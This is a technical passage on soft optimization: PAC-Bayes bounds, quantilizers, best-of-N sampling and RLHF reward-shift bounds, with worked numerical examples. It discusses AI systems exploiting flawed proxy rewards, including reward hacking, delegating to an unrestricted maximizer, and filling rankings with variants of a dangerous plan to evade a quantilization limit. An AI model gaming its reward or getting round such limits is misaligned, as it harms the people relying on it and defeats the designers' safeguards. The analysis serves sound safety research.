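This is the soft optimization objective with its sign reversed, where U = −r and β = 1/λ. The solution is therefore the Gibbs distribution, proportional to P(θ) · exp(−λr(θ)), as Alquier shows. So optimizing a training score softly minimizes an upper bound on true loss.

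This gives a reason for using the Gibbs distribution that does not involve belief. PAC-Bayes researchers call P a prior, but van Erven points out that it need not have anything to do with prior beliefs. The bound also holds for a training method that ends up at some other Q, using that Q's training loss and KL, whereas a Bayesian justification would apply only to the posterior.

Catoni's bound also gives a value for the temperature, β = 1/λ. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the exponent is the sum of the log-likelihoods of the n observations, which corresponds to λ = n when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. With λ = 800 and n = 10,000, each observation counts for 0.08 of its usual weight, so η = 0.08. If there were a million examples and the KL stayed at 5 nats, the best λ would be 8,000 and η would be 0.008. Each observation would count for less, but the Gibbs distribution would favor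 low training loss ten times as strongly because β would be ten times smaller. The learner could optimize harder because the training loss would be a more accurate proxy.

*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) studies a closely related rule that balances a function of the training error against a multiple of KL. Without such tempering, the multiple is 1 and the rule gives a form of Bayesian posterior. If the assumed noise model is wrong, this posterior can overfit however large the sample becomes. By the paper's formula, when some distribution near the prior has an error rate of 10%, the posterior's error rate can settle at about 28%. Any fixed multiple leaves some excess error in the worst case. To remove it, the multiple must grow with the sample size n, ideally at about the rate of √n. The corresponding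 multiple in Catoni's bound is n/λ, which is 12.5 in the worked example and also grows with √n.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation doesn't use a likelihood, so the bound doesn't depend on specifying one correctly. The derivation also doesn't assume that any predictor is correct, that P gives good predictors high probability, or that n is large enough for some limit to apply. The bound still holds if P is a poor choice, but it is weaker.

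The bound does assume that the training examples are independent and come from the same population as the cases the predictor will face. Suppose the 10,000 examples are 100 distinct ones, each copied 100 times. The errors average out only over the 100 distinct examples, so the gap that the bound can guarantee is about 0.2, not the 0.02 that the formula gives with n = 10,000. A larger sample also does not help if the training examples come from the wrong population or their labels have systematic errors, and a proxy reward may have errors of this kind.

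P and λ must also be fixed before the learner sees the data. Otherwise a learner could search through a billion predictors, take the one with the lowest training loss, and then choose a P that puts all its probability on that predictor. The KL would be zero, and the formula would give a gap of 0.014 no matter how much the search had overfitted.

The losses also need controlled tails. For unbounded sub-Gaussian losses, λσ²/(2n) replaces λ/(8n). Without some control on the tails, the exponential moment can be infinite, and then the bound gives no guarantee.

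Chugg and colleagues relax two of these conditions. Their version of Catoni's bound doesn't require a fixed sample size, so the learner can check the results continually and stop at any time. If a learner plans for 10,000 examples with λ = 800 and a KL of 5, the gap is at most 0.03 after 5,000 examples, 0.02 after 10,000 and 0.015 after 20,000. All three limits hold together with 95% confidence. Their method also covers examples that depend on earlier ones. The bound then applies to the average of each example's expected loss given the examples before it, which may differ from the loss on future cases.

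### Where PAC-Bayes guarantees are weak

A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. Alquier describes a small neural network that takes images of 100 by 100 pixels, has 100 hidden units, and restricts every weight to −1 or +1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks, so the KL divergence of any single one from a uniform P is about 693,000 nats. Even if that network classified 10,000 training images perfectly, the formula would only bound its error rate by 5.9, and an error rate can never exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not match the formula.) A million images would lower the bound to 0.59, which is still above the 0.5 error rate of random guessing between two classes. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds below 1 for practical networks, which revived interest in the subject.

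Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that a better choice of P cannot always solve the problem. Their example is among the easiest tasks in learning theory, finding the threshold that separates negative from positive examples on a line of whole numbers. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any method that picks a threshold consistent with them to have an error rate below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however long the line is. Yet for every learning algorithm and every number N, there is a distribution of examples for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the algorithm's true error exceeds 1/4 or the KL exceeds N. This holds for every P, even one chosen with full knowledge of that distribution.

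The difficulty arises because Livni and Moran adapt the distribution of examples to the algorithm. If the distribution of points on the line were known in advance, P could be uniform over a few well-spaced thresholds and the KL would stay small. Instead, they find a large set of points on which the given algorithm responds almost entirely to the order and labels of the examples rather than their exact positions. To classify well, the algorithm must switch from "negative" to "positive" somewhere among the examples it has seen. The example where it switches could lie almost anywhere in a long stretch of the line, so no single P is close to all the resulting Qs.

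This is a worst-case result, and Livni and Moran call its mild dependence on the length of the line perhaps its biggest caveat. Their theorem implies that the number of examples a PAC-Bayes analysis needs must grow at least as fast as the iterated logarithm of the length, which is the number of times one must take logarithms to get down to 1. For a line of 2^65,536 points, that number is only 5. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) uses the theorem to extend the limitation to other sets of classifiers, showing that a set can have a learner with a reliably bounded KL only if its Littlestone dimension is finite, meaning that an ideal learner that sees cases one at a time would make a limited number of mistakes.

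Grünwald and colleagues avoid the impossibility by letting P depend on the data in a limited way. They imagine a second sample as large as the training sample and pair each training example with one from the second sample. P may depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair was used for training. For thresholds, a suitable learning method then has a KL of at most log(2n), or about 10 nats when n = 10,000. The impossibility therefore applies to bounds that fix P before the sample is drawn, as soft optimization does with its base distribution.

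Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, ask what P must be like for the guarantee to be strong. They show that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how training loss is distributed when predictors are drawn from P. Nothing else about the predictors matters. With Catoni's bound one can see this by putting the Gibbs distribution into the formula, which gives

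lowest limit on E_Q[R] = −(1/λ) log E_P[exp(−λr)] + λ/(8n) + log(1/δ)/λ

The average in the first term is large enough only if P gives enough probability to predictors with low training loss. In an example from Picard-Weibel and colleagues, P is split evenly between a predictor that makes no mistakes on 500 examples and one that is wrong half the time. Catoni's bound then limits the true error of the Gibbs distribution to 6.2%, although the average training error under P is 25%.

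The condition is harder to meet for neural networks. To guarantee an error rate of 1.5% from 60,000 examples, with a 3.5% chance of failure, P must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare this requirement with what a prior could achieve on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A prior that labeled every image at random would give such predictors a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that started with the images sorted into 20 groups, each containing a single digit, and guessed the digit for each group would give them a probability of only 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰.

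Researchers therefore often train P on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. This is valid, but the final Q then stays very close to P, and most of the learning happens before the bound applies. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reviewed 14 published results of this kind. In 13 of them, taking the predictor trained on the first part and testing it on the rest would have given a better guarantee. They conclude that such bounds confirm that a network generalizes but don't explain why. They note that their figures come from Catoni's bound and that tighter bounds would place weaker requirements on P. They also cite a 2022 study that obtained tight bounds without training P on the data, by favoring compressible networks.

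These criticisms matter less for certifying a system than for explaining why learning works. A designer who optimizes softly chooses P because it already behaves acceptably, and does not need the bound to explain why it does. But the distribution of scores under P still limits what soft optimization can achieve at a small KL, because good actions that are extremely rare under P cannot become likely without a large KL.

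## The quantilizer bound and the errors it covers

The change-of-measure inequality limits the average error under Q only if extreme errors are rare enough under P, and a designer may be unable to check that they are. A simpler inequality uses only the average error under P, but it requires that no action be more than a fixed number of times as likely under Q as under P. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which maximizes expected proxy reward within such a limit.

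### The bound

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked ones until their probabilities under the base distribution P add up to q, and samples from them in proportion to P. An action above the cutoff has probability P(a)/q, and an action below it has probability zero. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from P itself. As q shrinks toward zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under P.

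Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, so that V(a) = U(a) − c(a) for some hidden cost c(a) that is zero or more. Let k be the average hidden cost under P. Since Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q,

E_Q[c] = sum of Q(a)·c(a) ≤ sum of (P(a)/q)·c(a) = k/q

and therefore

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives two examples of the bound. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the largest cost or on which actions incur costs.

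In the three-action example, the hidden costs are 0, 0 and 8, and k is 0.08. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the second action 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time. Its average hidden cost is 0.8, exactly ten times k. Its expected true reward is 0.4, compared with 0.04 under P. With q = 0.05, the third action's probability rises to 20% and the expected true reward falls to −0.2. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer always takes the third action, for a true reward of −5.

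The Gibbs distribution at β = 1 had a lower expected true reward (−0.56) than the 0.1-quantilizer, even though its KL divergence from P was smaller (0.33 nats against 2.30).

### Why no other distribution has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal for this purpose. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem and proves it in two steps.

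Let Q be any distribution whose density ratio Q(a)/P(a) has a largest value R, reached at some action a*. If all the hidden cost falls on a*, with c(a*) = k/P(a*), the average cost is k under P and Rk under Q. A designer who knows only k can't rule this out, so Q can't guarantee an average hidden cost below Rk. If a distribution instead gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under P, there is no guarantee at all, because the cost of that action does not affect k.

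The other step is to find which distribution earns the most proxy reward if its density ratio can never exceed 1/q. Under that limit, each action's probability is at most P(a)/q. The q-quantilizer maximizes proxy reward by giving the highest-scoring action its full allowance, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. It therefore earns at least as much proxy reward as any other distribution with the same largest ratio, and has the same limit on hidden cost.

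Carey applies the bound to methods that mix imitation with optimization, some of which pick the single action a that maximizes a weighted sum of its proxy reward and a measure of how typical it is under P. The density ratio for that action is 1/P(a). A fairly typical long answer from a language model might have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which would make the guarantee worthless. The soft optimization objective avoids this because its KL penalty makes the solution a distribution spread over many actions.

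### Choosing q

Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P and the average hidden cost k is 0.005. The top fraction q of actions has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2, so a q-quantilizer guarantees an expected true reward of at least 1 − q/2 − k/q.

| q | Expected U | Limit on average hidden cost | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.740 |
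| 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.100 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |

The guarantee reaches its maximum of 1 − √(2k) at q = √(2k), which is 0.1 here. Optimizing ten times harder, with q = 0.01, gives the same guarantee as imitation, which does not optimize at all. If k were 0.5 or more, imitation would have the best guarantee.

The same k can describe very different situations. If every action has a hidden cost of 0.005, the 0.1-quantilizer's true reward is 0.945. If instead one action in 100,000 is a disaster with a cost of 500, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and its expected true reward is at least 0.90.

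A moderate mistake about k does little harm. If k were really 0.02, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still guarantee 0.75, while the best choice, q = 0.2, would guarantee 0.80. But k may be hard to estimate even roughly. A designer who checked 10,000 actions from P would have a 90% chance of missing the one-in-100,000 disaster and would estimate k as zero. (A generalization bound for the proxy can sometimes supply k instead.)

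### Costs, gains and errors in both directions

Carey considers proxies that can also underrate actions. In his "robust reward problem", the true reward is U plus an unknown implicit reward, which is the proxy error with its sign reversed. The designer has demonstrations, which play the role of P, and knows only that the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. The designer wants the strategy with the highest guaranteed true reward. Which strategy that is depends on the range of values the implicit reward can take.

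If the implicit reward is never positive, there are only hidden costs, and Taylor's theorems apply. Carey extends them to hidden gains of up to some limit g. Gains on some actions can now offset larger costs on others, and the guarantee becomes

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − g(1 − q)/q

A quantilizer is still the best strategy, but hidden gains quickly weaken its guarantee. In the evenly spread example with g = 0.01, the best q is 0.17 and the guarantee is 0.84. With g = 0.05, the best q rises to 0.33 and the guarantee falls to 0.72. Once g reaches 0.495, imitation is best.

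The result is different when losses have a limit L but gains do not. Maximizing the proxy guarantees its highest value minus L, and imitation guarantees the base's average proxy reward minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two. As printed, Carey's theorem is that no strategy can beat either of them, but his proof supports only this weaker version. In the same example with L = 0.2, the maximizer guarantees 0.80, imitation 0.495 and the 0.1-quantilizer 0.75. The quantilizer guarantees less than the maximizer because the true reward of every action in the top tenth could be 0.2 below its proxy reward, with gains on actions that the quantilizer never takes offsetting these losses in the base average.

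A limit on losses does not by itself favor the maximizer. If there are also no hidden gains, the k/q limit applies again, and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.90 while the maximizer guarantees 0.80.

When errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee, because any other strategy takes some action more often than P does and another less often. Suppose that in the three-action case, the first action, with base probability 0.90, has a hidden gain of 1, and the second, with base probability 0.09, has a hidden loss of 10. These errors average to zero under P. But the 0.1-quantilizer never takes the first action and takes the second 90% of the time, so it loses 9 on average. Multiplying both errors by 1,000 leaves the average under P at zero but raises the quantilizer's loss to 9,000.

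Taylor had noticed this weakness. According to MIRI, she shows that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, everyday human actions may have large, distant effects, both good and bad, that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer could keep most of the harm and lose the benefits.

This failure depends on what the designer knows about P. Carey's condition limits only the net average error, in which gains can hide costs. A designer who can instead limit the average amount of overrating, counting underrated actions as zero, can treat that amount as the hidden cost. The original proof then gives

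E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − E_P[max(U − V, 0)]/q

This holds however large the errors are in either direction. The guarantee may be pessimistic because it leaves out the extra true quality of actions the proxy underrates. In Gans's three-output example, the proxy overrates only the "hack", by 0.24, so the average overrating under P is 0.0048. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 has a guaranteed true quality of about 0.61 and an actual one of 0.88. The guarantee is lower than the 0.743 that P achieves, so the designer could not conclude from it alone that quantilizing is an improvement.

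For a general-purpose autonomous system, it seems more realistic to assume that the proxy's errors have no practical limit in either direction. Quantilization suits tasks where doing somewhat better than the base distribution is enough, actions from that distribution rarely cause hidden harm, and their value doesn't come from benefits the proxy misses.

Carey's experiments only partly matched the theory. In three modified games, quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy. But in a pinball game, the only one with hidden costs and no hidden gains, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In a walking task, where the theoretical guarantee does not apply, the 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas the quantilizers tested were neural networks trained to copy the highest-scoring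 demonstrations.

### Best-of-N sampling and the Gibbs distribution

The quantilizer bound applies to any distribution with a known largest density ratio, including some that developers use routinely. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer itself as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N answers drawn from P. The system can return only an answer it has drawn, and the probability of drawing a particular answer at least once in N tries is at most N times its probability under P. The density ratio is therefore at most N, and any hidden cost averages at most Nk.

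*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact ratio. If no two answers have the same score, the ratio is a sum of N terms, none larger than 1, that depend only on the answer's rank. When each answer is rare, the ratio is close to N·F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of base answers that score lower. With N = 10, it is 10 for the best answers, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median.

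The Gibbs distribution's density ratio is exp(U/β)/Z. If proxy rewards lie in a range of width D, Z is at least exp(U_min/β), where U_min is the lowest reward, so the ratio is at most exp(D/β). This limit can be very loose. With evenly spread rewards and β = 0.1, it is exp(10), or about 22,000, but the largest ratio is actually about 10. That makes it possible to compare three methods with the same largest ratio, again with k = 0.005:

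| Method | Expected U | Largest ratio | KL (nats) | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.900 |
| Best of 10 | 0.909 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.859 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 10 | 1.30 | 0.850 |

The quantilizer has the best guarantee, as Taylor's quantilizer theorem implies. It also has the largest KL divergence from the base distribution, because every action it can take is 10 times as likely as under that distribution. The Gibbs distribution earns the most proxy reward for a given KL, so it would be the better choice if KL were the right measure of risk.

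Best-of-N and quantilizers depend only on the ranking of actions, so changing the proxy's scale doesn't change their largest density ratios. The Gibbs distribution's density ratio is bounded only if the rewards have an upper limit. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives the condition for the Gibbs optimum to exist: the average of exp(U/β) under P must be finite, as it is whenever U has an upper limit. Normally distributed rewards also meet this condition, but the density ratio then grows without limit as U rises, so the quantilizer bound gives no guarantee for the Gibbs distribution.

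Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at the quantilizer by another route. They maximize expected proxy reward minus a penalty on density ratios above a chosen number M, and prove that the solution is to sample from the top 1/M of the base distribution. Their reference list does not include Taylor, so this may be an independent rediscovery. (Carey mentions an earlier one, from 2017, in work on planning with a learned model.)

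To approximate this solution, the system draws N answers and returns a random one from the best N/M, rounded up. An answer a appears N·P(a) times on average among the draws, and the system returns each copy with probability at most M/N, so the density ratio never exceeds M. With 1,000 draws, the ratio is at most 10 if the system returns a random answer from the top 100, but it can approach 1,000 if the system returns the best one.

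Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that an answer has a higher true reward than an answer from P. They show that the loss from a faulty proxy is at most about M times the probability that U and V disagree about which of two base answers is better. This is the quantilizer bound with ranking mistakes as the hidden cost. For ordinary best-of-N, N replaces M, so the possible loss grows as the system draws more answers. But win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one as the same loss, so these results provide little information about rare disasters.

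A limit on the average squared error under P also gives a bound for expected reward, and it covers both overestimates and underestimates. If the largest ratio of Q to P is N, the average squared error under Q is at most N times its value under P. The average error under Q is therefore at most √N times the root-mean-square error under P. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least 0.17 times this limit, so growth proportional to √N is sometimes unavoidable. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and N = 100, the limit is 1.0 and the shortfall in these cases is at least 0.17.

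Measurements of the true reward can replace worst-case reasoning about the proxy. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the true value of several choices of N from logged answers, each with one observed true reward. They choose the N with the highest lower confidence limit on its improvement over the base, and keep N = 1 if no limit is positive. In large samples, this gives at least the chosen level of confidence that the result is no worse than the base.

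### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with little output?

One objection is that quantilizing is equivalent to limiting how much a system can output. An optimizer limited to n bits of output can choose among 2ⁿ actions. On this view, it is as capable as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ, apart from a small constant number of bits. A 0.1-quantilizer corresponds to about 3.3 bits and a one-in-a-million quantilizer to about 20. Quantilizers would then add nothing, since AI safety researchers had already considered limiting a powerful system's output and were mostly not satisfied with it.

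A quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ and an optimizer limited to about n bits can each roughly match the other. Suppose that P picks computer programs at random by flipping a coin for each bit. Any particular n-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best n-bit program. Conversely, a fixed list of random draws from P that is a few times 2ⁿ entries long almost certainly contains an action from the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, and an optimizer needs only slightly more than n bits to give that action's position.

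But this equivalence is about proxy reward, not the hidden cost that the quantilizer bound limits. Nobody has a reason to trust a base distribution of random programs. If a harmful program is 20 bits long, sampling from that distribution already runs it about once in a million choices, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer might run it every time. If the base distribution P instead describes careful human behavior, the same program might have a probability of 10⁻¹². The quantilizer would then run it at most once in a million choices, while an optimizer with 20 bits of output could still run it every time.

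Conversely, the optimizer may choose from a list of draws from P. If the list is random, this is best-of-N sampling, which has its own guarantee. The objection is correct that a very small q allows a lot of optimization, and the bound is correspondingly weak there.

### What the base has to supply

MIRI stresses that quantilization depends strongly on the base distribution P. If people following P cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 choices, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause one in every 100. The bound also covers only actions drawn from the base as specified. If the base is a model trained to imitate people, its probabilities may differ from those of real people. If the model takes some harmful action five times as often as people do, the bound on that action relative to human behavior rises from 1/q to 5/q. Language models are also trained on a lot of fiction, in which people may behave less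 sensibly than the designer would like.

A good base distribution can prevent some failures that nobody lists in advance. An agent that only has to reach a satisfactory score might do so by building a second agent that maximizes the score. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base. If the base is human behavior, and people would hand the task to an unrestricted maximizer once in 100,000 choices, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 1,000.

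If the base distribution P gave every distinct plan the same probability, a system could get around the limit by filling the top of the ranking with thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan. But if P fixes the total probability of all the variations together, adding more variations doesn't increase it.

Another suggestion is to skip the very top of the ranking, where the proxy is most likely to be wrong, and sample from, for example, the 85th to the 95th percentile. This has the same largest ratio as a 0.1-quantilizer, and so the same limit on hidden cost, but it gets less proxy reward. In the evenly spread example, the guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Skipping the top helps only if the designer knows not just k but also that the worst errors lie there.

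### Repeated choices

The limit of 1/q applies to one choice. If a system makes T choices and quantilizes each separately, a sequence of choices can become (1/q)^T times as likely as under P. Ten choices with q = 0.1 give a factor of ten billion. Even with q = 0.9, a language model that quantilized each word of a 100-word answer could make some answers about 38,000 times as likely. To keep the factor at 10 over 100 choices, q would have to be about 0.977 for each choice, which is close to imitating P.

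If the hidden harms of separate choices add up, the total is still at most 1/q times the base's, however many choices there are. But a combination of choices can also cause harm. Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and P makes each equally likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under P, so if harms only added up, the total would be at most twice the base's. Yet the trades could spell out a dangerous program that random trading would produce with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

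Quantilizing whole plans restores the original limit, because the ranking and the cutoff then apply to complete sequences. Suppose two choices have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Separate quantilizers with q = 1/8 always pick two values above 0.875, which makes each such pair 64 times likelier than under P. A single quantilizer with q = 1/8 picks from all pairs whose sum is at least 1.5 and makes each only 8 times likelier. Its expected total proxy reward is 1.67, compared with 1.875 for the separate quantilizers.

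The loss of proxy reward grows with the number of choices. Over 100 such choices, P earns a total of 50 on average, and using a separate 0.1-quantilizer for each choice earns 95. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans earns about 55, because the totals of random plans cluster near 50. A smaller q would earn more, but it would also raise the factor on hidden cost.

Assumptions about the structure of the costs can permit more optimization. If the hidden cost depends only on the states a system visits and adds up over time, the designer can limit how much more often the system visits any state than the base policy does. For a finite problem with known dynamics and a fixed discount rate, an efficient algorithm finds the best policy within this limit.

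*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related case, in which the observed reward is false in some states. Suppose an agent divides its time equally among 100 states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, and the true reward is 0 in five of them. The observed reward is correct in the other 95, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.855. The guarantee is lower if the agent has to spend much of its time traveling between high-reward states. According to the paper, the strength of such bounds depends heavily on what one assumes, including how common high-reward states are.

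## Sampling error and systematic error in a proxy reward

A proxy reward can be wrong because it is estimated from a limited sample or because it measures the wrong thing. A language model might solve 70% of its training problems but only 65% of new ones, because training favored whatever happened to work on those problems. Training on more problems would shrink this sampling error. A reward model that scores confident-sounding answers too high has a systematic error, which stays the same however many answers it scores.

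PAC-Bayes bounds and the RLHF penalty both contain a KL divergence, but the two divergences usually compare different things. The shared term can lead readers to mistake a guarantee against sampling error for one against systematic error.

### Parameter KL and output KL

In a PAC-Bayes bound for learning, P and Q are distributions over hypotheses. For a language model, a hypothesis is a setting of the parameters, so the divergence between P and Q is a parameter KL. In the soft optimization objective, P and Q are distributions over outputs, such as answers to a prompt, so the divergence is an output KL.

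Either the parameter KL or the output KL can be large while the other is small. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training and picks the one that scores highest on a fresh set of problems. If P gives the 20 versions equal probability, the parameter KL is log 20, or 3.0 nats. The output KL could still be in the hundreds if the chosen version gives answers that the original model would almost never give. Conversely, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. The output KL is then zero, but the parameter KL can be large if P is concentrated near the original parameters.

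A small parameter KL does limit how far the chosen version's outputs can be from those of a mixture, in which one of the 20 versions is drawn at random to answer. No answer can be more than 20 times as likely from the chosen version as from this mixture. But the mixture includes all the trained versions, and the designer trusts only the original model. If every trained version has learned to exploit the proxy, staying close to the mixture gives no protection.

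### When the proxy samples the true reward

If a designer can measure the true reward on any single task but not on all the tasks a system will face, the proxy reward is the average true reward over n sampled tasks. Its only error is sampling error, so PAC-Bayes applies in full.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes close to this case. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed PAC-Bayes bounds for this kind of training on Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model with four billion parameters. (A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing useful, such as an accuracy above −10%.)

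Their P covers possible changes to the model's parameters, and it halves a change's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A change that takes b bits to describe has a parameter KL of roughly b log 2 nats. With n tasks and K answers per task, true accuracy falls short of measured accuracy by at most

(1 + 1/√K) · √((b log 2 + 2 log b + log(2/δ)) / (2n))

The factor 1 + 1/√K appears because a language model answers at random, so even its accuracy on a single task is an estimate. Zhu and colleagues include this randomness in the proof by treating each answer as a fixed function of the task, the parameters and some random noise. The distribution of the noise does not depend on the parameters, so they can handle the noise like another part of the sample.

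Ordinary fine-tuning changes too many numbers for this bound to be useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained one model in the ordinary way, then trained a student model to imitate it. The student had only 3,984 trainable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. It kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy.

Their figures give the following gaps at 95% confidence. Each gap includes 2.2 percentage points because they measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 tasks instead of all of them.

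| Subject | Training tasks | Description of the change (bits) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Even after subtracting these gaps, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The change for mathematics has a parameter KL of about 5,400 nats. A KL of that size would leave a gap of more than 50 points with 10,000 tasks, but it accounts for less than 9 points with 456,285 tasks.

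The training didn't penalize output KL, and the formula has no term for it, so the guarantee would be the same whether or not the student's answers resembled the original model's. For a proxy of this kind, PAC-Bayes gives a reason to keep the parameter change simple, but not to keep the outputs close to a base distribution.

A simple test on held-out tasks would have given a stronger guarantee. Each training stage ran for 200 steps of 64 tasks, so it used at most 12,800 tasks. Testing the finished student on 4,096 held-out tasks would give a gap of about 1.9 points, by Hoeffding's inequality. Picard-Weibel and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier PAC-Bayes results. The bound does add evidence that a very short change to the parameters can produce most of the improvement.

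The guarantee also covers only tasks from the same population as the training tasks. For other subjects, Zhu and colleagues needed new tasks with known answers. They obtained guarantees above the original model's accuracy for nine of the twelve pairs of training and test subjects. In the worst case, a student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the original model's.

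### Samples that depend on each other

In many reinforcement learning problems, the samples are not independent. A robot's position at one moment depends on its position just before, so a thousand steps of one run carry less information than a thousand separate trials. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a bound that allows for this. Suppose that each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. For n long runs, the expected total reward falls short of the measured average by at most

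√(t · (KL(Q‖P) + log(2/δ)) / (2n(1 − γ²)))

Here t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which a run's state barely depends on where it started. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can be as high as 100. For 10,000 runs, a mixing time of 50 steps, a parameter KL of 5 nats and δ = 0.05, the gap is about 1.0. If the mixing time were actually 200, the gap should be about 2.1, and a certificate based on 50 would understate it. Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from how quickly correlations between rewards fade, and deliberately err on the high side.

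When the algorithm trained simulated robots using the bound, the certificates generally tightened as the robots improved, and performance was similar to or better than without the bound. The algorithm occasionally moves P toward the current Q. A certificate is then valid only if its data were collected after the last move, and the algorithm does collect fresh runs for each update.

Dependence between samples makes the gap larger, but the gap still shrinks as 1/√n. The simulator also supplies the true reward at every step, which a reward model cannot do.

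### The RLHF bound, term by term

In RLHF, a generalization bound can limit the reward model's average error on new answers from the models whose answers people compared. But optimization changes the distribution of answers, so the designer has to extend the bound to the new distribution.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that includes this step. They compare the objective that a developer measures on n prompts with K answers each (the reward model's score minus the KL penalty) with the same objective computed exactly and with the true reward. The difference is at most the sum of three terms:

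| Source of error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ)(1 + 1/√K) · √((KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ)) / (2n)) |
| Reward shift | C · ε |
| Clipping | β · average amount by which log-ratios exceed τ in size |

The sampling term uses a parameter KL, while the output KL enters through the penalty. Developers estimate the penalty by averaging log-ratios, the logarithms of answers' density ratios. A few extreme log-ratios can make this estimate very noisy, so developers often clip them at a threshold τ. Lowering τ makes the sampling term smaller but distorts the penalty more, and the clipping term accounts for this distortion.

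In the reward shift term, ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the distribution that supplied its training answers. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the new distribution has moved from that one. The average error under the new distribution equals the average, under the old one, of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root-mean-square density ratio, which is C, times ε. The square of C is also the average density ratio under the new distribution. (When Q is spread over several policies, the bound uses the average C.)

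Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.05, τ is 10, the parameter KL is 5 nats and δ is 0.05. The reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on answers from the base model, and the new policy is a 0.1-quantilizer of that model. Every answer it gives has a density ratio of 10, so C is √10, or about 3.2, and no log-ratio reaches the clipping threshold. With four answers per prompt, the terms are:

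| Prompts | Sampling | Reward shift | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.067 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.32 | 0 |

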